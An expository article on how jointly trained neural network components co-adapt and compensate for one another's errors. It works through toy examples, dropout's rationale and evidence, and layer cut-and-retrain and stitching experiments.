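# Co-adaptation and mutual error compensation between jointly trained network components

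## What joint training fixes and what it leaves free

A neural network is a mathematical function built from simpler functions, each of which transforms numbers according to adjustable settings called parameters or weights. A component is any separable part of a trained system, such as a single unit, a whole layer, one member of an ensemble, a module with a named job, or a policy that picks actions. Engineers usually train components jointly, which means adjusting many of them at once to make their combined output correct. Each component adapts to the others as they were during training, including their mistakes, so the finished system can be accurate even if its components are wrong or useless by themselves.

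The loss is a single number that measures how far the system's output lies from the target. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write the loss as a composition, in which the network turns an input into a prediction and a second function scores the discrepancy between that prediction and the right answer. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly and every other parameter stayed fixed. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step against its slope, recomputes the slopes and repeats. Because each slope is computed with the other parameters at their current values, the gradient for one component measures how small changes to it would affect the loss given the current state of the other components.

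Joint training computes one loss on the combined output and uses its gradients to train all the components, whereas separate training gives each component its own loss and passes no training signal between them.

In 1990, Bottou and Gallinari argued for joint training in *A Framework for the Cooperation of Learning Algorithms*. They considered recognition systems whose stages (signal processing, filtering, feature extraction, classification) were trained one after another and then linked. This approach did not guarantee that the stages, or even the choice of stages, were the best for the final goal. Bottou and Gallinari proposed writing the loss of the whole system as one composed function and minimising it. Each module then needs equations for its output, for the derivatives it sends back to the modules that feed it, and for the derivatives with respect to its own parameters. One backward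 pass distributes the error across all the modules, even when they come from different traditions. One of their examples connects a neural-network layer to learning vector quantization, a method that classifies an input by the nearest of a set of stored reference points.

They described this as "cooperatively training" the components, and the components do cooperate to reduce the global cost. But that cost has no term that measures whether each module does what its label suggests.

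### Two components that add

Suppose a system must output its own input, x, by adding the outputs of two components. If component A outputs x + b and component B outputs −b, the sum is x and the loss is zero for any fixed number b. With b = 7 and an input of 3, A outputs 10, B outputs −7 and the system outputs 3. If A should output x and B should output 0, each is off by 7.

Joint training by gradient descent can introduce an error into a component that had none. Suppose A outputs x + p and B outputs q, where p and q are adjustable and the two outputs should sum to x. The error of the sum is p + q, and the loss can be ½(p + q)². Its slope is p + q with respect to both p and q, so every training step changes them by the same amount. Training therefore drives their sum to zero and leaves their difference unchanged. If A starts wrong by 3 and B starts right (p = 3, q = 0), training ends at p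 = 1.5 and q = −1.5. B acquires an error because the loss depends only on the error of the sum, and its gradient contains no information about which component is wrong. Under separate training, with losses ½p² and ½q², q would have stayed at zero and p would have fallen to zero.

Ablation means removing a component or replacing its output and then measuring the change in the system. Here, removing B throws the output off by 1.5, so B looks useful even though its correct output is zero.

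A constant offset cancels on every input, but most compensating errors do not. Suppose the target is x, A outputs x + x², B outputs −x, and the training data contain only the inputs 0 and 1. The two outputs sum to x², which equals x at both inputs, so the system is exact on all the training data. At x = 2, it outputs 4 instead of 2. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a system later receives a distribution shift, and such a shift can undo a cancellation that was exact on the training data.

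Ordinary networks can also contain units that cancel one another. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer, where the output is the sum of the hidden units' values, each multiplied by a readout weight. It lists ways to change the parameters without changing the function, including adding a "zero group", a set of neurons that cancel one another through their readouts. For example, two units that respond identically to every input, with readout weights of +5 and −5, together add nothing to the output. Both are still active, and removing only one would damage the output.

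Theiss and colleagues also showed that internal activity can vary widely while the function stays fixed. They started with two-unit networks trained by gradient descent on a small logic problem, then added, copied and rescaled units. Networks that computed exactly the same function ended up with almost unrelated patterns of similarity among their hidden responses. This proves that such units are compatible with the function, but how often ordinary training produces them is an empirical question.

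### Two components in a chain

When the components are in sequence, the first multiplies the input x by u and the second multiplies the result by v, so the output is v·u·x. The target is again x.

The error on an input x is vux − x, which is (uv − 1)x. Half the average squared error is ½(uv − 1)² times the average of x². Scale the inputs so that x² averages 1, and the loss is

L = ½(uv − 1)²

To get the slope for u, hold v fixed and differentiate. The square contributes (uv − 1), and the product uv inside it contributes v:

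dL/du = (uv − 1)v

The same steps give dL/dv = (uv − 1)u.

So v affects both the size and the direction of the correction to u. Suppose u stays at 2. If v is 0.1, the slope for u is −0.08 and gradient descent raises u. If v is −0.1, the slope is +0.12 and gradient descent lowers u. If v is 0, u receives no correction. Under separate training with the loss ½(u − 1)², the slope at u = 2 would be 1 for any v.

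Any pair whose product is 1 brings the loss to zero, such as 1 and 1, 2 and 0.5, or −4 and −0.25. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives the same two equations from an actual network with three layers and no nonlinearities. For suitably preprocessed inputs and a special class of starting weights, learning in that network splits into independent parts, each described by the strength a of the weights into the hidden layer and the strength b of the weights out of it. The equation for a is τ da/dt = b(s − ab), where s is the strength of the relation to be learned and τ sets the time scale. With s = 1, the right-hand side is the slope for u with its sign reversed, as gradient descent requires.

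Saxe and colleagues also found that the starting weights determine which solution training reaches, because a² − b² stays constant throughout training in the limit of very small steps. In the toy example, a run that starts at u = 1.94 and v = 0 ends close to u = 2 and v = 0.5, while a run that starts with both at 0.1 ends with both at 1. Small random starting weights tend to give nearly equal a and b, so lopsided solutions come mostly from larger or uneven starting weights.

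With u = 2 and v = 0.5, the output is 0.5 · 2 · x = x, which has no error. Suppose an engineer notices that u doubles its input when it should leave it unchanged, and corrects u to 1 without changing v. The output falls to 0.5x and the loss rises from 0 to 0.125. The correction to u was right, but it made the system worse because v was suited to the old u. Correcting v to 1 as well brings the loss back to 0. More joint training from u = 1 and v = 0.5 would also bring the loss back to 0, but it would move u away from its correct value again, with the pair settling at about 1.20 and 0.83.

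### How far the toy examples reach

The chained example also applies to layers of many units, as long as there is no nonlinearity between them. Zhao and colleagues give the general form, in which multiplying one layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the function unchanged. The query and key matrices in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, have the same freedom. Together they determine how strongly one position in a text draws on another, and they enter that calculation only as a product.

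Most networks put a nonlinearity between layers, which leaves less of this freedom. A common choice is ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. For ReLU networks, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free positive scaling factor per hidden neuron, and it notes that the rescaling fails for the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh functions. With tanh, a unit's incoming weights can still change sign if the next layer's weights on its output do too, but weights of 2 and 0.5 no longer give the same result as 1 and 1. Units whose outputs cancel when summed don't need a particular nonlinearity.

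In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived a formula for every perfect solution of the two-layer linear network. The first layer may project inputs irrelevant to the task into the part of the hidden layer that carries the answer. A separate term in the formula for the second layer's weights compensates by cancelling exactly that interference. They then let the weights change randomly among the perfect solutions. The output stayed the same while the hidden activity changed. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden activity soon failed, but the network's second layer kept working because it had changed in step with the first.

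They also trained a nonlinear network, with 1,024 ReLU hidden units, on handwritten digits. They then altered its hidden responses to 1,024 training images until the responses together formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same.

Noise in the weights narrows the choice of solutions in the chained example. Noise in the inputs does not, because it reaches the output only through the product uv. If u and v receive small independent errors of variance σ², an exact pair incurs an extra loss of about ½σ²(u² + v²), which is more than twice as large for 2 and 0.5 as for 1 and 1. Braun and colleagues proved more generally that, in linear networks, robustness to weight noise favours solutions with small hidden activity and small readout weights. The training data then fix the pattern of similarity among hidden responses, but the responses themselves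 can still be rotated or reflected. In the chained example, the pair −1 and −1 is therefore as robust as 1 and 1, although each component reverses the sign of its input. Their proof concerns which solutions exist and how they respond to noise, but does not determine which one a given training run will reach.

### Wrong by what standard

So far, calling a component "wrong" has relied on a standard from outside the loss. A component's reference function is the input-output behaviour against which someone judges it right or wrong. A's reference function was to output x, B's was to output zero, and u's and v's were each to multiply by 1. Error compensation occurs when one component's deviation from its reference function offsets another's, so that the combined output stays right.

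Whether two components are compensating for each other's errors depends on the reference functions chosen for them. Let x be a temperature in degrees Celsius. Suppose A is a thermometer that reports in kelvins, x + 273.15, and B supplies the conversion, −273.15. This is the additive example with b = 273.15, but now each component is correct by its own reference function. They have a division of labour, in which they do different jobs and the output needs both. The loss is zero under either description, so tests that distinguish compensation from division of labour need evidence other than the loss.

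A component is co-adapted when its usefulness depends on the particular components it trained with. Suppose one training run ends at u = 2, v = 0.5 and another at u = 1, v = 1. Both systems output exactly x, but combining the u of one run with the v of the other gives either 2x or 0.5x. The kelvin thermometer also needs a partner, but any conversion routine written to the public convention will work, so the thermometer depends on a convention that many parts share. This strict sense of co-adaptation goes back to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which describes a detector "only helpful in the context of several other specific feature detectors". The paper proposes dropout as the remedy, which randomly omits half the detectors on each training case.

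### Dependence and correlation

Many writers use "co-adaptation" more loosely, for units whose activity rises and falls together. *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (2015) starts from units that rely on one another to fit the training data and treats high correlation as the result. *RotationOut as a Regularization Method for Neural Network* (2019) makes the looser sense its definition. It measures co-adaptation as the distance between the covariance matrix of a layer's activations, which records how each pair of units varies together, and that matrix's diagonal. It acknowledges that mutual information, which also captures other kinds of dependence, may be the better measure. The *Co-adaptation* entry in machinelearning.wtf, a popular glossary, uses the term only for highly correlated behaviour.

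The correlation between two components' outputs does not determine whether either component depends on the other for accuracy. In the additive example, B outputs the same number on every input, so its covariance with A is zero, yet A is accurate only when paired with this particular B. If a system instead averages two components that each output x, their outputs are perfectly correlated, but using either one alone is just as accurate.

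Measurements on language models support the same conclusion. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured the computation that layers produce only together. For a pair of layers, this is the later layer's contribution with the earlier layer in place minus its contribution with the earlier layer skipped. A difference of zero means that the later layer's contribution does not depend on the earlier layer. Across seven models of up to 7 billion parameters, pairs of layers with more similar activity tended to have less of this joint computation, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.66. The sign is the opposite of what the looser definition would suggest, although similarity between layers is related to correlation between units and not the same quantity.

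The joint computation also grew during training in every model, for groups of two to six adjacent layers, and the models depended on it. In Pythia-6.9B, an openly released research model, deleting the part that requires three adjacent layers together multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 809. A random change of the same size in the same place only doubled it. The gap was much smaller in another model, Amber-7B. These results show that the layers depend on each other, but not whether they divide the work or compensate for each other's errors, since either would produce joint computation.

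The cases below differ in how the components are connected and in which losses train them. In some cases the components add or average their outputs, as A and B do. In others they form a chain, like u and v, or one component's output changes the data another trains on. Some cases use one loss on the final output, some use a separate loss for each component, and some combine the two.

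## Hidden units and the case for dropout

In the simplest case, the components are hidden units, which lie between a network's inputs and its outputs. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values that reach it, applies a nonlinearity and passes on the result. Training adjusts all the units to reduce the same loss. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Geoffrey Hinton and four colleagues at the University of Toronto argued that such units learn to correct one another's mistakes, and that these corrections cause overfitting, in which a network does worse on new data than on its training data. Their remedy, dropout, improved accuracy on many tasks, but later researchers have disagreed about whether it did so by breaking up mutual corrections.

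### How dropout works

Ordinary training runs the whole network on every example. Dropout changes this as follows:

1. For each training example, switch off each hidden unit with probability 0.5, independently of the others. A unit that is off outputs zero.
2. Compute the output and the loss with the units that remain.
3. Send the gradient back through those units only, and adjust their weights.
4. Restore the missing units and make a new random draw for the next example.

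After training, the full network makes the predictions. About twice as many units are active, so each unit in the next layer would receive a sum about twice as large as in training. Halving the outgoing weights of every hidden unit corrects this. More generally, if training keeps each unit with probability p, the correction is to multiply that unit's outgoing weights by p after training. An equivalent version divides the outputs of the surviving units by p during training and leaves the final weights unchanged.

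Dropout can also remove inputs, though usually at a lower rate, such as 20%. *Adaptive Dropout* (2025), a paper on sharpening low-resolution images, modifies the procedure so that the network blends each feature with a dropped-out copy of itself and learns the proportions.

### The argument from co-adaptation

The same five researchers spelled out their reasoning two years later. As Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, present it, the argument has four premises:

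1. Gradient descent adjusts each unit given what all the other units are doing.
2. A unit may therefore change in a way that fixes the mistakes of particular other units.
3. Such corrections fit the training data but fail on new data.
4. Random omission makes every particular partner unreliable, so a unit must be useful alongside many different sets of others.

They concluded that dropout reduces overfitting because it prevents co-adaptation.

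The first premise follows from the definition of a gradient. The second describes something that can happen, as when component B started with no error and developed one that offset half of A's. How often this happens in real networks is an empirical question.

The claim that corrections fail on new data needs the most support. Some do fail, as x + x² and −x did at the input 2, but constant offsets cancel on every input. Srivastava and colleagues supported the claim with an analogy. They suggested that ten conspiracies of five people each are more likely to succeed than one conspiracy of fifty, because the large one needs everyone to play their part correctly and breaks down more easily when conditions change.

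Hinton and colleagues also compared dropout to sexual reproduction, based on a 2008 theory by Livnat and colleagues. Sex breaks up sets of genes that work well only together, so on this theory evolution favours genes that work with many random partners, a property called mixability. The comparison explains where the idea came from, but it is not evidence about neural networks.

A short calculation supports the premise about unreliable partners. Suppose that, on some input, the output should be 3 and two units contribute a and b to it. Dropout keeps each contribution with probability ½ and doubles it if it survives. The first contribution is then either 2a or 0, which averages a and has variance a². The same holds for b, so the expected squared error is

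(a + b − 3)² + a² + b²

Without dropout, only the first term counts, and the pairs (10, −7), (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5) are equally good. With dropout, their expected errors are 149, 9 and 4.5. The error is largest for (10, −7) because its two large contributions partly cancel, and dropping either unit leaves the other's contribution uncorrected.

Dropout discourages large contributions that cancel, but it does not push a unit towards any particular job. By the earlier reference functions for A and B, the correct pair on an input of 3 is (3, 0). In the calculation, dropout favours (1.5, 1.5) over this pair, although both components are then wrong. The best pair under dropout is (1, 1), which adds up to 2 instead of 3. With n units, the best contribution is 3/(n + 1) each, so the shortfall becomes negligible in a wide layer.

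### What the experiments measured

The results that made dropout famous are all error rates. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best published result for a standard network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Hinton and colleagues reduced that to about 130 by dropping half the hidden units, and to about 110 by also dropping 20% of the pixels. On TIMIT, a speech benchmark, dropout lowered the recognition error of a pre-trained network from 22.7% to 19.7%. On a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes of photographs, it lowered the error of a single network from 48.6% to 42.4%, compared with a previous record of 45.7%.

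The ImageNet comparison isolates the effect of dropout better than the MNIST one. On ImageNet, both error rates came from the same architecture, with a limit on the size of each unit's incoming weights. On MNIST, the figure of 160 came from earlier work, and dropout wasn't the only change. The dropout networks also had a limit on incoming weights, which allowed much larger training steps at the start.

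Srivastava and colleagues later separated these effects by training one MNIST architecture in several ways. The error was 1.62% with weight decay (a penalty on squared weights), 1.35% with the limit on incoming weights instead, and 1.05% with both that limit and dropout. The limit alone gave nearly half of the total improvement, but dropout helped with either form of weight control.

They also varied the amount of training data. Dropout gave no improvement with only 100 or 500 digits. As the data set grew, the benefit increased and then shrank. They argued that a large network can memorise a very small data set despite the noise. Dropout therefore does not reliably prevent overfitting on very small data sets, where the risk is greatest.

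None of these figures measures co-adaptation. They would look the same if dropout worked for some other reason.

The direct evidence came from pictures of first-layer units' incoming weights. Each weight belongs to one pixel, so a unit's weights form a picture of the pattern that excites it. Hinton and colleagues displayed 100 randomly chosen pictures from a network trained with dropout and 100 from one trained without it. The dropout pictures looked like pen strokes, while the others were hard to interpret. The researchers took this as confirmation that the dropout features were less co-adapted.

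The 2014 comparison used autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their own input, each with a single layer of 256 hidden units. Again, the units trained with dropout looked like detectors of edges, strokes and spots, while those trained without it did not seem to detect anything meaningful on their own. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that the units trained without dropout had co-adapted, and that breaking up co-adaptation was probably the main reason dropout led to lower errors on new data.

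A picture of a unit's weights does not show whether the unit depends on others. A stroke detector might be useful only in combination with one particular unit, and a unit with an unreadable pattern might be useful whatever the other units do. Dropout also reduced the units' average activation from about 2.0 to about 0.7, which may have changed how the patterns looked.

The two autoencoders also had similar errors on test images. If the units trained without dropout were correcting one another, their corrections worked about as well on new images as on the training images. The clearest pictures of supposed co-adaptation therefore came from a network in which it did no visible harm. This counts against the premise that such corrections fail on new data, at least for this network. It doesn't refute the premise in general, because an autoencoder with fewer hidden units than pixels may have little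 room to overfit.

A better test would compare networks trained with and without dropout, measuring how much each unit's contribution changes when particular other units are removed. Kim and Lim's measure of what layers compute only together could also be applied to units. The test would have to account for other units compensating for the removed one, which happens in language models.

### Averaging and weight penalties

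Hinton and colleagues also explained dropout as a form of model averaging. A layer of N units has 2^N possible subsets, so dropout trains many smaller networks that share their weights. The full network with halved weights approximates the average of their predictions, and averaging many different predictors usually reduces error.

For a network with one hidden layer and a standard classification output, the full network gives exactly the geometric mean of the probabilities from all the smaller networks, rescaled to sum to 1. Unless the smaller networks all agree, the full network assigns the right answer a higher log probability than they do on average. This does not guarantee that it will do better than a network trained without dropout, which is the comparison that matters in practice.

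An experiment by Srivastava and colleagues fits the averaging account well. They applied dropout to a small genetics data set on which researchers had already tried Bayesian neural networks, which average over many settings of the weights and give more influence to settings that better fit the data and the prior assumptions. On a measure where higher is better, the Bayesian networks scored 623 bits, the dropout network 567, and an ordinary network that stopped training early 440. More careful averaging therefore did better than dropout, without randomly omitting any units. But the Bayesian networks were also far smaller, so averaging was not the only difference.

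A third explanation treats dropout as a penalty on large weights. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked this out for generalised linear models, which have no hidden units. Such a model adds up weighted input features and converts the sum to a prediction. Logistic regression, for example, converts it to a probability. The average effect of dropping features is to add a penalty to the ordinary loss. For logistic regression with half the features dropped, the penalty is approximately

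½ Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ² βⱼ²

In this formula, xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in example i, βⱼ is the weight on that feature, and pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i. The product xᵢⱼβⱼ is the feature's contribution to the sum, so the penalty squares each contribution, as in the two-unit calculation. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is largest when pᵢ is one half and shrinks as pᵢ approaches zero or one.

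Dropout does not penalize a feature's weight in examples where the feature is zero, so a model can put a large weight on a rare feature, provided that its predictions are confident whenever the feature appears. Weight decay penalizes a large weight by the same amount, no matter how rarely the feature occurs. Wager and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with 50 rare, informative features and 1,000 useless ones. With 75 training examples, accuracy on test cases that contained an active informative feature was 73% with dropout and 66% with weight decay. Over all test cases, accuracy was 55% and 53%, respectively.

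Dropout helped in this experiment even though there were no hidden units to co-adapt. A defender of the original argument could reply that the weights on the input features co-adapt instead. Hinton and colleagues made a similar point about naive Bayes, which trains each feature separately and multiplies the resulting predictions. With very little data, naive Bayes often beats logistic regression, which trains each feature to work well alongside all the others.

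Yet even in this simple model, dropout rewards one kind of joint dependence. Wager and colleagues found that it favours rare, informative features only if they are "positively co-adapted with other features", so that together they produce a confident prediction.

The account of dropout as a penalty is harder to apply to networks with hidden layers. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2016) defines the dropout penalty as the expected loss with dropout minus the loss without it. With hidden ReLU units, this penalty can depend on the target outputs and can be negative. In one example, the network outputs 0 when the target is 8, for a squared error of 64. Randomly dropping units sometimes raises the output towards 8, which lowers the expected error to 54. The dropout penalty for these weights is therefore −10, whereas an ordinary penalty on the size of weights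 is never negative.

The three explanations overlap. In the two-unit calculation, averaging over the possible omissions produced the penalty a² + b², which raised the loss of the cancelling pair. They differ on why the resulting network does better on new data. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout*, strengthened the case for the penalty account in networks with one hidden layer. They proved that, under a mild condition on the inputs, a small dropout penalty limits how far the error on new data can exceed the error on the training data. Their proof does not assume that units were correcting one another's mistakes.

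### Does dropout prevent co-adaptation?

Helmbold and Long also questioned whether dropout discourages co-adaptation. They considered perhaps the simplest increasing function, where the output should be 0 when all inputs are 0 and 1 when all inputs are 1. A network can represent it with positive weights alone. But if inputs drop out at random, a sum over the remaining inputs varies between draws, which increases the expected loss.

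Negative weights can remove most of it. Take three inputs, and ignore the rescaling of the ones that survive. Let three hidden units compute

x₁,  x₂ − x₁,  x₃ − x₁ − x₂

with ReLU replacing any negative result by zero. If only x₃ survives, the units output 0, 0 and 1. If x₁ and x₃ survive, they output 1, 0 and 0. The total is 1 unless all three inputs drop out. With enough copies of this group, losing some of the hidden units matters little.

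Helmbold and Long proved that, with more than 18 inputs and wide enough hidden layers, every set of weights that minimises the expected dropout loss includes at least one negative weight. The result also holds for two inputs, where networks without negative weights have an expected loss of at least 0.125, while very wide networks with negative weights can get close to 0.1.

They then trained 1,000 pairs of small networks on the task, with both networks in each pair starting from identical weights. The network trained with dropout ended with more negative weights in 584 pairs, fewer in 338 and the same number in 78. So the tendency appears in training too, but it is far from uniform. Counting negative weights does not show whether the networks had formed groups like the one above.

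The group does look co-adapted in the strict sense, since each unit responds only when the inputs read by the earlier units are missing. On complete inputs, the first unit responds and the other two output zero, so those two only compensate for inputs that dropout removes. One could equally call this a division of labour, and Helmbold and Long say only that such weights are "arguably" co-adaptation. Their result does show that dropout can lead units to jointly offset the noise it creates.

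Arora and colleagues argued instead that dropout does prevent co-adaptation. However, they studied dropout applied only to hidden units, which leaves no input noise for negative weights to cancel. They also defined co-adaptation differently, as a few units dominating the output.

Their measure starts from each unit's flow, which is its typical activation multiplied by the size of its outgoing weight. It then compares the sum of the flows with the square root of the sum of their squares:

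φ = (sum of flows) / (√n × √(sum of squared flows))

For n units, φ is 1 if all the flows are equal and 1/√n if a single unit carries all the flow, so a high value means little co-adaptation under this definition. Arora and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten 4s from 7s, with dropout rates from 0 to 0.75. Higher rates gave more even flows and a smaller gap between training and test error. Wider networks had less even flows at any rate.

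This measure cannot detect error compensation because it ignores the sign of each contribution. For the two units whose outputs should add up to 3, the cancelling pair (10, −7) has flows of 10 and 7 and scores 0.98, close to the ideal. The pair (3, 0) has no cancellation but scores only 0.71, the lowest possible value for two units. The experiment shows that dropout spreads contributions more evenly, but the penalty that Arora and colleagues derived is better evidence that dropout discourages cancellation. That penalty adds up the squared contributions of the hidden units, so large opposing contributions increase it.

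Shen, Tian and colleagues (2019) concluded instead, in *Continuous Dropout*, that ordinary dropout does little against co-adaptation within a layer. They treated covariance between units as the sign of co-adaptation. When an input drops out, every unit that receives it changes at once, so the units vary together. Each shared input adds to the covariance between two units in proportion to the variance of the random multiplier applied to that input. That variance is ¼ when the multiplier is 0 or 1 with equal probability, as in ordinary dropout, and 1/12 when it is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They therefore proposed drawing the multiplier from a continuous distribution. Their argument shows that dropout makes units vary together, but not that one unit depends on another.

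Dropout also does not remove compensation between layers. In the chain with factors u and v, dropping either the input or the intermediate value makes the output zero, whatever the factors are. The expected dropout loss therefore depends only on the product uv, so the pairs (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) have the same loss. Weight decay, like noise in the weights, favours (1, 1). Helmbold and Long proved more generally that scaling one layer of a ReLU network up and another down to compensate leaves the dropout loss unchanged, provided that the biases, the constants added inside each unit, change to match. A layer trained with dropout can therefore still depend on the scale of the layer before it.

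## Layers cut apart and retrained

Researchers can test how much a layer depends on its neighbours by discarding the upper layers of a trained network and training new ones on top of those that remain. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues did this with an eight-layer image classifier in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). When they cut the network near the middle, the rebuilt version was less accurate than the original, even though it had the same architecture and learned the same task from the same images.

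### The 2014 experiment

The experiment was a control in a study of transfer learning, in which engineers reuse layers from a network trained on one task in a network for another. Yosinski and colleagues split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images. For each half, they did the following:

1. Train all eight layers.
2. Copy the first n layers into a new network and freeze them, so that later training leaves their weights unchanged.
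3. Give the layers above them new random weights.
4. Train only those upper layers, on the same half of the data.

They tried every n from 1 to 7. The original networks classified 62.5% of held-out images correctly. The paper plots the accuracies of the rebuilt networks without listing them, but describes this pattern:

| Layers frozen | Layers retrained | Accuracy of the rebuilt network |
|---|---|---|
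| 1 or 2 | 7 or 6 | Same as the original |
| 3 | 5 | Lower |
| 4 or 5 | 4 or 3 | Lowest |
| 6 | 2 | Slightly lower |
| 7 | 1 | Almost the same |

Yosinski and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because neurons on neighbouring layers had adapted to one another while training together, and the new upper layers could not rebuild that relationship alone. They called this "fragile co-adaptation". In ordinary transfer learning, accuracy may fall because the copied layers lack something the new task needs, but here the task never changed.

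When the copied layers could keep learning, accuracy returned to about the original level at every cut. Restarting the upper layers from random weights was therefore not enough to cause the loss, which appeared only when the lower layers could not change.

Near the top of the network, there is little to relearn. With seven layers frozen, only the output layer trains, and its loss has no poor local minima where gradient descent could get stuck.

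When Yosinski and colleagues froze layers from a network trained on A and trained the rest on B, accuracy fell slightly at layer 3 and more from layer 4 upwards. They compared these results with the same-task control and attributed most of the loss at layers 3 to 5 to broken co-adaptation, and most of the loss at layers 6 and 7 to features specialised for A. Without the control, they might have attributed all of the loss to specialisation.

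### What the loss of accuracy shows

The original upper layers had reached 62.5% accuracy using the same frozen features, and the new upper layers had the same architecture, so weights that would restore that accuracy existed. Sato, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019) noted in *Breaking Inter-Layer Co-Adaptation by Classifier Anonymization* that retraining could in principle find the old solution but usually doesn't. The experiment therefore measures what gradient descent finds from a new random start. Accuracy on held-out images cannot show whether the new layers fitted the training images less well or fitted them in a way that generalised less well.

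This test can miss co-adaptation, as the chain with factors u and v shows. If we freeze u at 2 and retrain v from a random value, the loss is ½(2v − 1)², so v reaches 0.5 from any starting point and the system is exact again. Yet u and v are still co-adapted, because a v from another training run may not suit this u. The test detects only co-adaptation that is hard to relearn. So the good results at layers 1 and 2 do not show that those layers would work with upper layers trained elsewhere.

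A loss of accuracy after retraining does not imply that the original layers were compensating for each other's errors. The frozen layers might compute something useful that only works in combination with layers that are hard to learn.

Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer, and the result can depend heavily on how that layer is trained. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined two large image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, after the second of their 24 layers and trained only the joining layer. Training it directly on a classification task gave an accuracy of 25.1%. Training it first to make the stitched network's final features match SigLIP2's, and then on the same task, gave 51.7%. The frozen layers and the design of the joining layer were the same in both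 runs. With the join after layer 22, the two methods gave 68.6% and 71.8%.

Mai and colleagues suggested that direct training worked poorly because the gradient had to pass back through many frozen layers to reach the join. The 2014 experiment did not have this problem because its trainable layers were next to the output. But in both cases, the accuracy after retraining is only a lower bound on the accuracy that the frozen parts can support.

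### Training against many classifiers

Sato and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of co-adaptation during training. They divided a network into a feature extractor (the lower layers) and a classifier (the upper layers). As the two adapt to each other in joint training, the features can become more tangled and the boundaries between classes more complex.

Their method, Feature-extractor Optimization through Classifier Anonymization (FOCA), keeps replacing the classifier. The training program draws a small batch with examples of every class and trains a new classifier on it from random weights. It then uses this classifier's errors on another random batch to adjust the extractor, and discards the classifier after one or a few such adjustments. Formally, the extractor's parameters φ minimise

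Σ E_θ[ L(C_θ(F_φ(x)), t) ]

where F_φ(x) is the extractor's output for image x, C_θ is a classifier with parameters θ, t is the correct answer, and L is the loss. The average E_θ runs over the possible small-batch classifiers, and the sum runs over the training data. At the end, the extractor stays frozen while a single final classifier trains on all the data.

The temporary classifiers have to be weak, because a strong one would draw intricate boundaries that the extractor could fit. If they are too weak, however, training does not converge. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, each temporary classifier trained on 100 images for 32 steps.

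Sato and colleagues proved that, in a special case, FOCA gives all training examples of a class the same features and gives different classes different features. The proof assumes two classes, a linear classifier, a squared loss, and an extractor flexible enough to minimise the loss on every example at once. Training a classifier on any sample that covers both classes would then give the same result.

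On CIFAR-10, the features of each class lay nearly along a line instead of at a point. After Sato and colleagues scaled the features to equal length, they formed compact clusters. Along the direction that best separated one class from the rest, the spread between the two groups was up to 247 times the spread within them, compared with 6 to 7 times for the jointly trained networks.

They also repeated the cut-and-retrain test on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 500 training images per class. These are the percentages of test images that each network got wrong:

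| Training method | CIFAR-10, joint | CIFAR-10, new classifier | CIFAR-100, joint | CIFAR-100, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.51 | 14.15 | 44.04 | 51.81 |
| Noise in classifier weights | 11.87 | 12.66 | 43.77 | 50.57 |
| Dropout in classifier | 13.43 | 14.95 | 43.24 | 51.14 |
| Batch normalisation | 9.65 | 10.32 | 39.28 | 47.91 |
| FOCA | – | 11.06 | – | 43.33 |

Every jointly trained network did worse with a new classifier. Error rose by at most 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by 6.8 to 8.6 points on CIFAR-100. Dropout did not visibly reduce the increase, but that comparison is confounded because the original dropout classifier on CIFAR-100 had 512 units in each hidden layer and its replacement had only 128.

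FOCA had a lower error than plain joint training on both data sets, but joint training with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard mean and variance, had a lower error still. On CIFAR-100, the batch-normalised network also lost the most accuracy when it received a new classifier. The network that is most accurate with its original classifier can therefore also be the one that depends on it most.

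FOCA's clearest advantage was that its final classifier needed very little data. Trained on a single image per class, the classifier had an error of 14.45% on CIFAR-10 and 46.03% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 error was lower than that of every new classifier trained on all 50,000 images with a jointly trained extractor. However, the FOCA extractor had already learned from all 50,000 labelled images, so the network as a whole did not learn the task from 100 examples.

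### Parts that fit other networks

FOCA produces an extractor that isn't tied to any particular classifier, but the final classifier still has to be trained on that extractor's features. In *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations*, Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari (2021) sought components that would work together without further training.

Gygli and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on STL-10, a similar image set that shares nine of its classes. They then connected each network's feature extractor to the other's classifier. When the networks had been trained independently, these combinations scored 10.6% on the shared classes, which is chance level. They explained that separate networks learn to detect different patterns, scale their signals differently and put even equivalent features in a different order.

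They tried three ways of making the parts compatible:

- Starting both networks from the same random weights raised the score to 25.1%.
- Giving both extractors a shared extra output module, which had to tell how far an image had been rotated, raised it to 50.1%.
- Giving them a shared module that had to recognise the nine common classes raised it to 65.8%.

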